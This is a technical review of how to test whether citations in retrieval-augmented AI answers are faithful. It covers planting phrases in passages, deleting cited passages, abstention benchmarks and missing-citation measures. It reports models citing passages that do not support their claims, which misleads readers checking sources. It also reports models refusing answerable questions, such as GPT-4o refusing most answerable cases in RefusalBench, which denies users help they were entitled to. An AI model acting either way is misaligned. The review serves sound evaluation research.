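| "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889 [3]." | The citation moved to another supporting passage, which is not a failure |
| "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889 [5]." | The citation followed the planted phrase |
| "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889 [1][5]." | The edited passage joined the original citation |
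| "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1958 [5]." | The answer changed, so the two citations are not comparable |
| "I don't know." | Abstention |

### The original experiment

Wallat and colleagues introduced the test in December 2024 with Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters. They gave it 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, with five Wikipedia passages for each.

Command R+ attaches its citations to particular words. According to Cohere's *RAG Citations*, a documentation page for a later model in the same family, each citation records the start and end of a stretch of text, the text itself and a list of sources. Wallat and colleagues could therefore copy the exact words that had a citation attached. These were typically about four tokens long and often just a name.

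In one case, the model was asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and answered "Carl Weathers", citing two sources. The researchers added his name to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and gave the model that passage as well. The model then cited all three for the name.

They tried three kinds of passage:

| Passage that received the words | Edited cases | Old statement reappeared | Model cited the edited passage for it | Rate |
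|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, retrieved for another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant according to the model, but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The rates cover only cases in which the old statement reappeared in the new answer. Wallat and colleagues dropped the rest because a different source may have been the right one to cite for a new statement. This is reasonable, but it removes about a third of the cases after the edit has had its effect. With all edited cases in the denominator, the rates would be at least 9, 39 and 35 percent. They could be higher because, in some of the dropped cases, the model may have cited the edited passage for a reworded version of the statement.

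The researchers also checked whether the edited passages contained the claim. When the model had cited an edited passage, they asked the question again with only that passage in the prompt. The model made the same claim in 14 to 21 percent of these runs, compared with 30 to 43 percent when it received passages it had originally cited. They concluded that most of the edited passages did not contain the claim.

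That conclusion is probably right, but the check is weak. Even with the original sources, the model reproduced the statement less than half the time, so we can infer little about a passage's content when the statement is missing. When the model did reproduce the statement from an edited passage, it might have remembered the answer or taken the planted name as a hint. Reading a sample of the edited passages would settle the matter more directly.

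### The controlled reproduction

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added the no-edit control that the original lacked. Their prompt allowed only one citation per sentence, so an edited passage could gain a sentence's citation only by replacing another source.

In one test, the researchers asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

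They used three placements similar to the original ones. They inserted the phrase into a retrieved passage that the answer did not cite, a passage that it cited for a different sentence, or a passage from another question that replaced an uncited one. The first was their main measure because a deployed system often has relevant passages that it does not cite.

The new answer may word the claim differently, so the scoring software first has to find it. Khan and Bhuyan compared the sets of words in two sentences, $A$ and $B$, by their Jaccard similarity:

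$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In claim-aligned scoring, the best-matching sentence counted as the same claim if its similarity was at least 0.3. For example, "It was finished in 1889" and "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889" share three of their nine distinct words, so their similarity is 0.33, just above the threshold. The software then checked whether the matching sentence cited the edited passage.

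Two sentences can share most of their words and still make different claims. "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1958 [5]" has a similarity of 0.75 to the original sentence, so the software would record that the citation followed the planted phrase, even though the answer had changed. A tester should also compare the values in the two sentences.

The table gives the attributable rates with claim-aligned scoring. HAGRID is a set of questions with cited answers based on Wikipedia. RAGTruth is a collection of RAG answers based on web passages, and people have checked the answers for unsupported content.

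| Dataset | Uncited passage | 95% interval | Passage from another question | Passage cited for another sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 10.4–17.8% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 6.2–12.0% | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 11.8–18.2% | 7.6% | 19.7% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 1.8–3.9% | 2.1% | 10.6% |

Khan and Bhuyan describe the main result as roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia datasets. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the total across the three datasets is 145 of 1,123, closer to one in eight. The three search agents trained from this model did no better. The last column is less reliable because, outside RAGTruth, it is based on only 13 to 43 questions per dataset.

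Some switches in the main placement may also be harmless. Khan and Bhuyan selected passages that the answer had not cited, but with one citation per sentence, an uncited passage can still support the claim, as [3] does for the Eiffel Tower. A citation that switches to such a passage is still correct. A passage from another question is much less likely to support the claim, and rates for that placement were lower on every dataset. Harmless switches may explain part of the difference, although passages on the same topic may also be cited more often for other reasons.

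### Why the control matters

With greedy decoding, the control rate for an uncited passage should be zero, so it doesn't need to be measured with further runs. Removing the four words restores the exact original prompt, and the model gives its original answer, which does not cite that passage. Khan and Bhuyan checked this on 10,720 records from the two placements that only add words. Six had a control rate above zero, all from answers that repeated the same sentence. At higher temperatures, an unedited run can produce a different citation by chance, so a tester who uses a deployed system's normal temperature has to measure the control rate.

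As a control, the researchers repeated the runs that used a passage from another question, but without the copied phrase. The models cited that passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2 percent.

The control makes the biggest difference when the answer already cites the edited passage for something else. Suppose the system answers, "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889 [1]. It is 330 metres tall [2]." The tester plants "Eiffel Tower was completed" in [2] and looks for [2] anywhere in the new answer. It will usually be there, because it is still the source for the height. A tester who counts this as a failure will report a very high failure rate even if the citation for the date never changes from [1] to [2].

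Khan and Bhuyan demonstrate the mistake on their own data:

| Dataset | Cited anywhere, phrase planted | Cited anywhere, no phrase | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58 of 69 (84%) | 69 of 69 | −15.9 |
| QAMPARI | 97 of 123 (79%) | 123 of 123 | −21.1 |
| HAGRID | 50 of 61 (82%) | 61 of 61 | −18.0 |
| RAGTruth | 558 of 623 (90%) | 623 of 623 | −10.4 |

The raw rates of 79 to 90 percent are high, but they are below the control rate, which is 100 percent because the researchers chose only passages that the original answer cited. Any disturbance to the answer can therefore only lower the rate, so the negative differences don't show that models avoid passages with planted phrases. Claim-aligned scoring of the same records gives the positive rates of 10.6 to 19.7 percent in the earlier table.

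This mistake does not explain the 55 percent in the original experiment, because Wallat and colleagues counted only the citations for the selected statement. But they ran no control, so some of those citations might have occurred without the planted words.

Looser scoring has less effect on the rates for uncited passages, but it still raises them. When Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation anywhere in the answer, Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 14.0 to 17.8 percent on Natural Questions and from 2.9 to 7.1 percent on RAGTruth.

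A no-edit control cannot show which feature of the edit moved the citation, because adding any four words to the end of a passage might have some effect. To isolate the effect of the claim's words, the tester could add four words from an unrelated claim in the same place and compare the two rates. Position may matter too. Khan and Bhuyan always put the phrase at the end of the passage and suggest varying its position in future tests.

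### What a moved citation proves

Suppose the system answers 1889 both times but cites [5] after the edit. [5] contains no completion date for the Eiffel Tower, so the new citation is wrong and the year cannot have come from that passage. It may have come from [1] or from the model's training data. The test cannot distinguish these cases, because in both the model might have arrived at 1889 first and then chosen a citation by matching words.

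The original citation of [1] may therefore have been faithful. Wallat and colleagues write that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness, and Khan and Bhuyan write that roughly one in seven is unfaithful. Both claims are stronger than the test supports. The rates measure how often a tester can attract a citation by planting words in a passage, and the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers could be higher or lower.

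Some evidence from inside a model suggests that choosing a citation can be partly separate from producing the answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, each with either a document that answered it or a similar document about something else. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence.

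In one example, the document gives Kampala as the capital of Uganda, and the question asks for Uganda's capital. The internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question strongly affected the citation, and copying them between runs could restore or break it, even though the question was the same in both. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that these values mark the name as also occurring in the document. The values at the answer word were not among the most influential, although they should matter if the citation depends on how the model found the answer.

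They also found that strengthening the components involved in citing by 20 percent restored more than 90 percent of missing citations and barely affected whether the answers were correct.

If other models choose citations in this way, planting "Eiffel Tower" in a passage could lead them to cite that passage, wherever the date came from. But van Dort and Heuss studied one small model, mostly with a single document in the prompt. They also did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not establish how far that process overlaps with choosing citations.

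Using an invented tower would help show where the claim came from, because the model can only have read the tower's completion date in a passage. If the model then cites the passage containing the planted phrase, memory cannot explain the citation. If citations follow planted phrases at similar rates for invented and well-known facts, that would suggest the test mainly measures how the model matches words.

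#### When citing the edited passage is correct

If the planted words support the claim, the system should be free to cite them. If the tester had copied "Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889" into [5], that passage would support the claim on its own, even if the sentence looked out of place. The four-word rule usually avoids this with long sentences but can fail with short ones. "Berlin is Germany's capital" has only four words, so a tester following the rule would copy the whole claim.

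Other phrases fall in between. "Heath Ledger plays the" contains the answer to the question, and the researchers added it to a passage that mentions the Joker, so a reader could guess the missing word. Two other phrases in that sentence are just as long, ignoring punctuation, and one of them, "Ledger plays the Joker", would have come much closer to supporting the claim. Such a small difference in the choice of phrase could change whether the moved citation is a failure.

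Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a related objection, that the model may have cited the edited passage because it was following the prompt. The prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and after the edit that passage did contain the claim's words. They have not read a sample of the moved citations to see how often this explanation fits.

Shared words can mislead an automatic checker as well as the system being tested, so people should judge whether each edited passage supports its claim, without seeing the system's answers. The tester could also report results for copied phrases that contain the answer separately from results for those that do not. If copying "Eiffel Tower was completed" into passage [5] makes the citation move there, that is a clear error, since those words contain no date.

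### Why the published rates differ

Published results for planted phrases and value substitution range from about 1 to 57 percent, but they measure different things.

| Study | Edit | What the rate counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallat and colleagues | The claim's words added to another passage | Statements for which the model cites the edited passage, alone or with others | Statements that reappeared | 12–57% |
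| Khan and Bhuyan | The claim's words added to an uncited passage | Claims whose only citation is now the edited passage | All claims tested | 2.9–14.8% |
| Abbas and colleagues | A value replaced in every passage that contains it | Answers that keep the original value | Answers the test could classify | 1.2–15.7% |

The same claim can pass one test and fail the other. A model that answers 1889 from its training data and always cites [1] passes the planted-phrase test, although its citations are not faithful. It fails value substitution because it still answers 1889 after the tester changes the date in the passages to 1893. A model that takes the date from [1] but chooses citations by matching words fails the planted-phrase test, because it cites [5] when the tester plants a phrase there. It passes value substitution because it answers 1893 when the passages give that year.

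Khan and Bhuyan tested Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions and found a failure rate of 14.0 percent. Abbas and colleagues tested the same model on ASQA and found a rate of 8.2 percent. Neither rate is a correction of the other, and adding them would not give a total failure rate because some claims may fail both tests.

Abbas and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are lower than the 12 to 57 percent in the original planted-phrase experiment. The first, and the most important, is that the two tests detect different failures, so their rates need not agree. One test finds citations without support, and the other finds answers produced without using the passages.

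Their second reason is that the upper end of the range comes from a condition designed to provoke the failure. But every planted phrase is designed to provoke it, and Khan and Bhuyan found a much lower rate when they planted phrases in the same kind of passage.

The third reason is the mistake with passage titles, which had roughly doubled the rates in their first version. This explains why their early figures of 12 to 22 percent seemed closer to the earlier study's. But the mistake cannot have inflated the planted-phrase results, because that test does not require the original value to disappear from the prompt.

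The gap between 57 and 14 percent needs a separate explanation, since both figures come from phrases planted in relevant but uncited Wikipedia passages, for questions from Natural Questions. Excluding the statements that did not reappear explains only part of the gap, because the higher rate would still be at least 39 percent if they were included. The number of citations allowed may matter more. Command R+ cited three of its five passages for a statement on average, so it could add the edited passage and keep its original sources, whereas Qwen2.5-7B had to drop its original source to cite the edited one.

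If Command R+ cites an edited passage alongside two that each support the claim, ALCE's citation recall remains 1 and precision falls to 2/3. A reader who opens all three sources will still find the evidence. But if Qwen2.5-7B replaces its only supporting citation with the edited passage, recall falls to 0 and the reader has no cited source that supports the claim.

The two experiments also used different models, prompts and ways of choosing the phrase, so they cannot show how much each difference contributed. A fairer comparison would run both models on the same edited passages, once with a single citation per sentence and once with no limit on the number.

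## Removing or replacing the cited passage

Planting a phrase leaves the original source available to cite, but deleting or replacing that source removes the claim's support. A trustworthy system should then find other support, drop the claim or abstain, rather than cite a remaining passage that doesn't support the claim.

### The procedure

1. Run the question normally and save the answer and the passages.
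2. Mark every passage that supports the claim, checking titles as well as text.
3. Delete the cited passage. Leave the others in the same order, with the same numbers.
4. Ask the question again with an otherwise identical prompt.
5. Put the passage back, then repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other supporting passages.
6. Delete all the supporting passages together and ask again.
7. Find the claim in each new answer and check whether the cited passage supports it.

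Many systems number the passages they receive, starting from 1. If the tester deletes [1] and the software renumbers the rest, the passage on the Eiffel Tower's height becomes [1]. An answer that still reads "completed in 1889 [1]" then cites the wrong passage, but a script that only compares the text of the answers from before and after the deletion would record no change.

In a replacement test, the tester replaces the cited passage with one that does not support the claim. This keeps the number of passages the same, whereas deletion shortens the prompt and moves the later passages forward. As a control for deletion, the tester can remove a passage that supports nothing in the answer, such as [5], the article on Tokyo Tower. If the citation for 1889 also changes in this control, the shorter prompt may be the cause.

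The table shows the possible outcomes for the claim "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889 [1]", first after deleting only passage [1] and then after deleting both passages that give the date.

| Outcome | Example | [1] deleted | [1] and [3] deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited to another supporting passage | "It was completed in 1889 [3]." | Acceptable | Impossible |
| Kept without a citation | "It was completed in 1889." | Incomplete, since [3] supports it | Acceptable if the system may answer from memory |
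| Kept with a citation that does not support it | "It was completed in 1889 [2]." | Failure | Failure |
| Withdrawn | "It is 330 metres tall [2]." | Unhelpful but not misleading | Acceptable |
| Abstention | "The passages do not give the year." | Too cautious, since [3] gives it | Acceptable |
| Replaced by a different claim | "It was completed in 1958 [5]." | Failure | Failure |

A citation to the deleted passage belongs in the third row, because that passage is no longer in the model's context. How to judge the second row depends on what the operator has promised users. Wallat and colleagues would accept an uncited claim from memory, but a system advertised as answering only from its documents should abstain.

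Removing a passage gives less evidence about where the original answer came from than value substitution does. If the system cites [3] after [1] is removed, the original date may have come from either passage or from memory. If the system still answers 1889 with both passages removed, it may have taken the date from [1] the first time. If it declines to answer, it may have memorized the date but be following an instruction to use only the passages. Removal is better suited to testing whether the system cites passages that don't support its answer. For that test, the remaining passages must not reveal the date indirectly, for instance by giving Gustave Eiffel's year of birth and his age when the tower was finished.

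### CUE-R: removing, replacing and duplicating one passage

For their removal experiment, Jain and Vedam took questions from HotpotQA and a similar dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, and used a keyword-based retriever to find five passages for each question. They prompted the model to answer only from those passages and to return its answer, its confidence, a one-sentence reason and a list of the passages it had relied on, which served as its citations.

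The researchers then chose one passage per question to change. They preferred a passage that the model had listed and whose title matched an article known to contain part of the evidence. If no passage met both conditions, they chose one the model had listed. If the model had listed none, they chose one with a matching title, or otherwise the top-ranked passage. They ran each question again with the chosen passage removed, replaced by a related passage without the evidence, or duplicated.

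| Model and dataset | Questions | Unedited | Removed | Replaced | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, HotpotQA | 200 | 58.5% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen-3 8B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 100 | 54% | 39% | 37% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2, HotpotQA | 100 | 69% | 48% | 49% | 67% |

On HotpotQA, removing one well-chosen passage lowered Qwen-3 8B's share of correct answers by 30 percentage points (95 percent interval: 22.5 to 37.5). With no passages, the model answered 22 percent of questions correctly, so removing that one passage eliminated most of the benefit of retrieval. This comparison is rough because only the prompt without passages invited the model to use its own knowledge.

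After the cited passage was removed, GPT-5.2 gave about 70% as many correct answers as before, while Qwen-3 8B gave about half as many. GPT-5.2 may remember more of the facts, or it may make better use of the four remaining passages. Running it without any passages would help separate these explanations, but Jain and Vedam report such a run only for Qwen-3 8B.

The passages in these tests were chosen because they were likely to matter, so deleting a random passage would probably cause a smaller drop. The type of replacement made no visible difference to correctness. On about 99 questions, Qwen-3 8B scored 35.4 percent whether the replacement was random, similar to the question or similar to the deleted passage.

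#### What the scores leave out

A fall in correct answers does not measure how often citations fail. One question asked for the population of the county that contains Brown State Fishing Lake. Qwen-3 8B gave the right figure, 9,984, but answered "Unknown" without the passage about the county. Abstaining was the right response, but the scoring counts it as an error, just as it would a confident wrong number.

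Jain and Vedam also calculate a grounding score, the share of listed passages whose titles match the articles known to contain the evidence. For Qwen-3 8B on HotpotQA, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.39 after removal and to 0.35 after replacement. Because the score depends only on titles, passage [2], which comes from the same article as [1], would count as good grounding for the Eiffel Tower's completion date even though it does not contain that date. A model that abstains and lists no passages scores 0, the same as one that lists only irrelevant passages.

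Their measure of how far the model's behaviour changed needs similar care. It combines the change in the set of listed passages, the change in the answer and the change in stated confidence:

$$D = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{|E \cap E'|}{|E \cup E'|}\right) + 0.3\,\mathbf{1}[y \neq y'] + 0.2\,|c - c'|$$

$E$ and $E'$ are the sets of listed passages before and after the edit, $y$ and $y'$ the answers, and $c$ and $c'$ the confidence levels. If the model listed two passages and the tester deletes one, $D$ is 0.25 even if the model still lists the other and nothing else changes. The method itself therefore accounts for part of the average of 0.63 after removal. For the same reason, a tester who deletes a cited passage should not report "the citation changed" as a finding.

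Duplication does not have this problem, and $D$ averaged only 0.07. In a further check on 60 questions, a copy at the front of the prompt changed the listed passages more than a copy at the end. These were all exact copies. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) reports that *GroupQA* found paraphrased repetition can change a model's answer more readily than the same number of distinct documents. A corpus full of reworded press releases might therefore give different results.

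### Redundant passages and jointly necessary ones

When two passages contain relevant evidence, the tester needs three deletions to tell how the answer depends on them.

| Dependence on passages A and B | Delete A | Delete B | Delete both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (redundant) | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| Both are needed (jointly necessary) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Only A is needed | Fails | Survives | Fails |
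| Neither is needed | Survives | Survives | Survives |

Jain and Vedam ran all three tests on 51 HotpotQA questions. In 7 of them (13.7 percent), only deleting both passages harmed the answer. With so few questions, the 95 percent interval is wide, from about 7 to 26 percent. The pattern fits redundancy, perhaps with some help from the model's memory. Jain and Vedam instead call the two passages complementary and interpret the result as evidence of joint necessity, but if both passages had been necessary, deleting either one would have broken the answer. In their example, about the *Animorphs* books, the model named the right series when it had either of two articles and a wrong one when it had neither.

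Another figure from this experiment needs checking before anyone uses it. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the losses in answer score from the two single deletions and $d_{12}$ the loss from deleting both. The score measures how closely an answer's words match the reference, from 0 to 1. The average losses were 0.205, 0.186 and 0.493. Jain and Vedam define synergy as the extra loss beyond the worse single deletion,

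$$\text{synergy} = d_{12} - \max(d_1, d_2)$$

and report an average of 0.046. The average of $\max(d_1, d_2)$ must then be $0.493 - 0.046 = 0.447$. This is more than the two single losses added together, 0.391. Since the larger and smaller losses for each question add up to $d_1 + d_2$, the smaller one must average $0.391 - 0.447 = -0.056$. In other words, the milder deletion must have improved the answers on average.

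That is possible, because deleting a passage can remove a distraction, but Jain and Vedam do not mention it. The results for individual questions would show whether the synergy figure is right. The counts for single and joint deletions are enough to show that redundancy occurs.

#### Which passages to delete

The rule for testing citations follows from redundancy. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026), which deals with knowledge graphs built by AI agents, records the evidence for each item as support sets, then tests those records by deleting evidence and deriving the item again. The same idea works for a claim. Let $S_1, \dots, S_m$ be the smallest sets of passages that each support the claim. Deleting a set $R$ leaves the claim without support only if

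$$R \cap S_i \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every } i$$

The Eiffel Tower's completion date has two support sets, {[1]} and {[3]}. Either passage supports the date on its own, so the tester has to delete both to leave it unsupported. The claim "The tower was completed in 1889 and is 330 metres tall" has the support sets {[1], [2]} and {[3], [2]}, because only [2] gives the height. Deleting [2] alone leaves that claim unsupported as a whole, although [1] and [3] still support the date.

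It is simplest to split a sentence that states several facts and test each fact separately. If passages [1] and [3] both support a fact, deleting each one alone shows whether the citation moves to the other, and deleting both shows what the system does when no good source is left. A tester who deleted only [1] would mistake a system that can fall back on [3] for one that handles missing evidence well.

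Redundancy also affects the importance scores given to individual passages. If [1] and [3] are interchangeable, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so both appear unimportant. Shapley values avoid this by averaging a passage's contribution over every order in which the passages could be added, which gives each of the two a score of 1/2. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses Shapley values and notes that passages retrieved for the same question tend to overlap. An exact calculation with five passages requires 32 runs, one for each subset. Methods such as ContextCite instead estimate importance from changes in the answer's probability.

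### Abstaining when no passage supports an answer

Once the tester has deleted every passage that supports the answer, a system that may use only its passages should abstain, but many still answer. *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (2025) tested several citation methods, running on Llama 3 models and GPT-4o, with questions for which neither the documents nor the model's own knowledge provided the answer. They refused to answer between 1.5 and 29 percent of these questions, depending on the set-up.

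Some benchmarks score abstention and citations together. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024) introduced the Trust-Score, the average of separate scores for answer correctness, citations and grounded refusals. It also introduced Trust-Align, a set of training examples that includes refusals. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) used the Trust-Score to test a different kind of training, which rewards a model for correct answers, supporting citations and appropriate refusals.

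The grounded-refusal score is easy to misread because a model that never refuses still scores above zero. The score averages two $F_1$ scores, one for answering the answerable questions and one for refusing the rest. If a share $a$ of the questions is answerable and a model answers everything, the first is $2a/(1+a)$ and the second is 0, so the model scores $a/(1+a)$. On the ASQA test set, where 610 of 948 questions were answerable, such a model scores 39 percent. On ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts, a model that answered everything scored 23.9 percent, so about 31 percent of the questions must have been answerable.

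That share and the published scores are enough to calculate how often Qwen-3 8B answered or refused when it should not have. The second and third rows come from this calculation.

| Qwen-3 8B on ExpertQA | Prompt only | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 98.6% | 29.1% |
| Unanswerable questions answered | About 98% | About 16% |
| Answerable questions refused | Under 1% | About 43% |
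| Grounded-refusal score | 26.0% | 70.6% |
| Citation score | 54.2% | 82.5% |

After training, the model answered almost exactly as many questions as the passages could support, but nearly two fifths of the questions it answered could not be answered from the passages, and it refused many that could. This is still a large improvement. Sim and colleagues also noticed responses with sufficient evidence in the reasoning but a final answer claiming there was none, so testers should read a sample of the refusals.

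A tester therefore needs two abstention rates, one with the supporting passage deleted and one with nothing edited. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) reports both kinds of rate. Models that had not been trained to weigh evidence refused to answer 0 to 63 percent of questions with insufficient evidence. After training on worked examples of weighing evidence, models refused 90 to 100 percent of these questions, but also 1 to 12 percent of answerable ones. The unnecessary refusals were more common when fewer of the documents supported an answer.

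*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) rewrote answerable questions and passages to introduce six kinds of flaw, including missing information. With a single document, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, refused correctly in 73 percent of cases. With several documents, DeepSeek-R1 did best, at 47 percent. A refusal counted only if the model also chose the right reason, so the models refused more often than these figures show. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3 percent of the single-document cases where it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60 percent of the answerable ones.

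Newer models also differ widely in how readily they abstain. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash passages with one fact changed consistently. The prompt told the models to cite sources and to refuse if the evidence was insufficient or inconsistent. GPT-5.4 refused 5.4 percent of the time, Gemini 18.1 percent and Grok 24.7 percent, although the passages agreed on an answer. Only 1 to 3 percent of answers gave the original value alone, but the study did not classify the citations attached to them. Removing the evidence altogether could produce quite different rates.

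The same three models then judged the answers against the original passages, and they reported a factual error in 153 of 400 verdicts on refusals. Some of those refusals said that the evidence was missing, which was false of the passages the judge saw. In a removal test, the judge should therefore receive the edited passages.

The prompt can also make abstention unlikely. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) found that models answered most questions when the prompt asked them to choose between trusting the passages and trusting their own knowledge, which left no obvious way to abstain. A model might also abstain more readily if deletion leaves no search results than if it leaves [2], [4] and [5], which all look relevant. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) studies search agents whose retrieval tool can return nothing when no passage matches the question well enough.

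Few of these studies report how often the unsupported answers carried a citation. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), on systems that help banks investigate possible money laundering, comes closer. It removed an important piece of evidence and scored whether the explanation and citations changed accordingly. An ordinary RAG system scored 0.57, and one that checked its explanations against altered evidence scored 0.76.

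### Benchmarks that reward answers from memory

Some robustness benchmarks count an answer from memory as a success even when the evidence has been removed. In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on questions about company filings, economic surveys and housing policy. In one condition, they cut the answer out of the relevant passage and kept the rest. The scoring required a model to give the correct answer again if it had been able to answer without any passage, and to reply "no such info" otherwise.

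However, the prompt required every model to answer strictly from the passages, so a model that could have answered without them would lose credit if it followed the instruction and abstained. Scores for altered documents ranged from 0.36 to 0.51, which may partly reflect this conflict. The scores also include a condition in which the passage kept the answer but changed its wording, so they are not abstention rates. Neither the prompt nor the scoring involved citations.

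*GRACE* (2026) takes the opposite approach. If the necessary evidence is missing, it marks a correct guess from memory as wrong unless the model says the evidence is insufficient. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) likewise does not accept a guess from memory as a valid refusal. Assuming the model knows the date and [1] and [3] are deleted, the two approaches would score the Eiffel Tower answers as follows.

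| Answer | Scored for the correct answer | Scored for admitting missing evidence | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was completed in 1889 [2]." | Pass | Fail | Does not support the claim |
| "It was completed in 1889." | Pass | Fail | None |
| "The passages do not give the year." | Fail | Pass | None needed |
| "The passages do not give the year, but it was 1889." | Pass | Pass | None |

Neither rule distinguishes the first answer from the second, although only the first cites a passage that does not contain the date. Testers can still use the questions and edited passages from such a benchmark if they ask for citations in the prompt and check the source of every answer the model still gives after the deletion.

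## Testing what happens when citations are missing

A system can leave out citations even when every supporting passage is in its prompt. A tester can count the citations the system should have given but didn't. The tester can also delete the citations from a finished answer and ask the system to put them back, or stop asking for citations and see whether the answers change.

### Good answers with incomplete citations

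The tester first has to decide which citations an answer needs. The prompt in *VeriCite* requires each sentence to cite at least one passage, but one is not always enough. The sentence "Tokyo Tower opened 69 years after the Eiffel Tower was completed" needs passage [5] for the opening in 1958 and either [1] or [3] for the completion in 1889. If the system cites only [5], the answer is right but the citation is incomplete, because the reader cannot verify the 69 years from that passage alone.

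In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) distinguish missing citations from bad answers. In their example, someone asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One passage names Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If the model answers "1960", they call it response failure, because no combination of passages supports that answer and better citations would not help. If the model gives the right date but doesn't cite the passage that names the capital, they call it citation failure. Measures such as citation recall give a low score in both cases.

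Their benchmark, CiteControl, varies how the answer relates to the evidence. It combines four datasets, each with about 20 passages per question.

| Dataset | Questions | Passages needed | Does the evidence contain the answer's wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | Short factual questions | One | Yes |
| BoolQ-M | Yes-or-no questions, with real names replaced by invented ones | One | No |
| MuSiQue | Questions that require a chain of facts | Two to four | Only the last passage in the chain |
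| NeoQA | Two-step questions, or the time between two events, in invented news | Usually two | One article for two-step questions, neither for time spans |

The datasets specify the right answer and the passages needed to verify it, so the test does not depend on a support checker. Buchmann and Gurevych keep only the questions that a model answered correctly, then measure how much of the evidence it cited. For a correctly answered question $i$, let $E_i$ be the set of necessary passages and $C_i$ the model's first $|E_i| + 1$ citations. With $Q$ as the set of correctly answered questions, filtered recall is

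$$R^f = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q}\frac{|C_i \cap E_i|}{|E_i|}$$

The limit on the number of citations stops a model from scoring well by citing everything. In the coup example, a model that cites only the report of the coup scores 1/2.

### What happens as the evidence becomes more complex

Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models, from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5.2. The table gives filtered recall for six of them. The last column, calculated from their counts, is the share of correct MuSiQue answers that lacked at least one necessary citation.

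| Model | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA | Incomplete on MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% | 99.3% | 54.3% | 61.6% | 83% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2% | 98.8% | 49.1% | 61.4% | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.6% | 99.8% | 68.0% | 80.8% | 62% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8% | 99.9% | 76.1% | 81.4% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6% | 100% | 74.2% | 91.1% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% | 93.8% | 30% |

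When one passage was enough, all six models nearly always cited it, even if it only implied the answer. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models, managed only 41 to 45 percent on these datasets. All the models did worse when they needed several passages. GPT-5.2 had a recall of 87 percent on MuSiQue, but three in ten of its correct answers had incomplete citations.

Most of these failures were missing citations. In its incomplete MuSiQue answers, GPT-5.2 gave one citation too few on average, and about 89 percent of the citations it gave were correct. Models were best at citing the passage that contained the answer's wording and often missed passages needed for earlier reasoning steps. On NeoQA, most models cited better for questions about time spans, where neither article contains the answer, than for two-step questions. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that when one passage matches the answer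 exactly, the model focuses on it and neglects the other.

Filtering out wrong answers raises Qwen3-32B's recall on MuSiQue from 62.5 percent to 76.1 percent. However, it also means that each model is scored on different questions. Phi-4's filtered recall of 75.4 percent is slightly above GPT-OSS-120B's, but Phi-4 answered only 36 percent of the questions correctly, while GPT-OSS-120B answered 64 percent correctly. The questions Phi-4 got right may have been easier to cite sources for. To compare two models, a tester should also report recall on the questions that both answered correctly.

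A citation to the right passage can still be incomplete if it points to too little of the text. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that a citation to a single sentence may omit essential information and force the reader to search the surrounding text. For example, "It was finished in 1889" supports a claim about when the Eiffel Tower was finished only if the reader can see what "it" refers to.

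### Combining three ways of citing

Buchmann and Gurevych also tried to fill in the missing citations. Their method, Citention, gives each passage a score from each of three sources:

- **Generation.** The probability the model assigned to the citation when it wrote the answer, or zero if it did not cite the passage.
- **Attention.** How strongly the model's internal attention links the words of the answer to the words of the passage.
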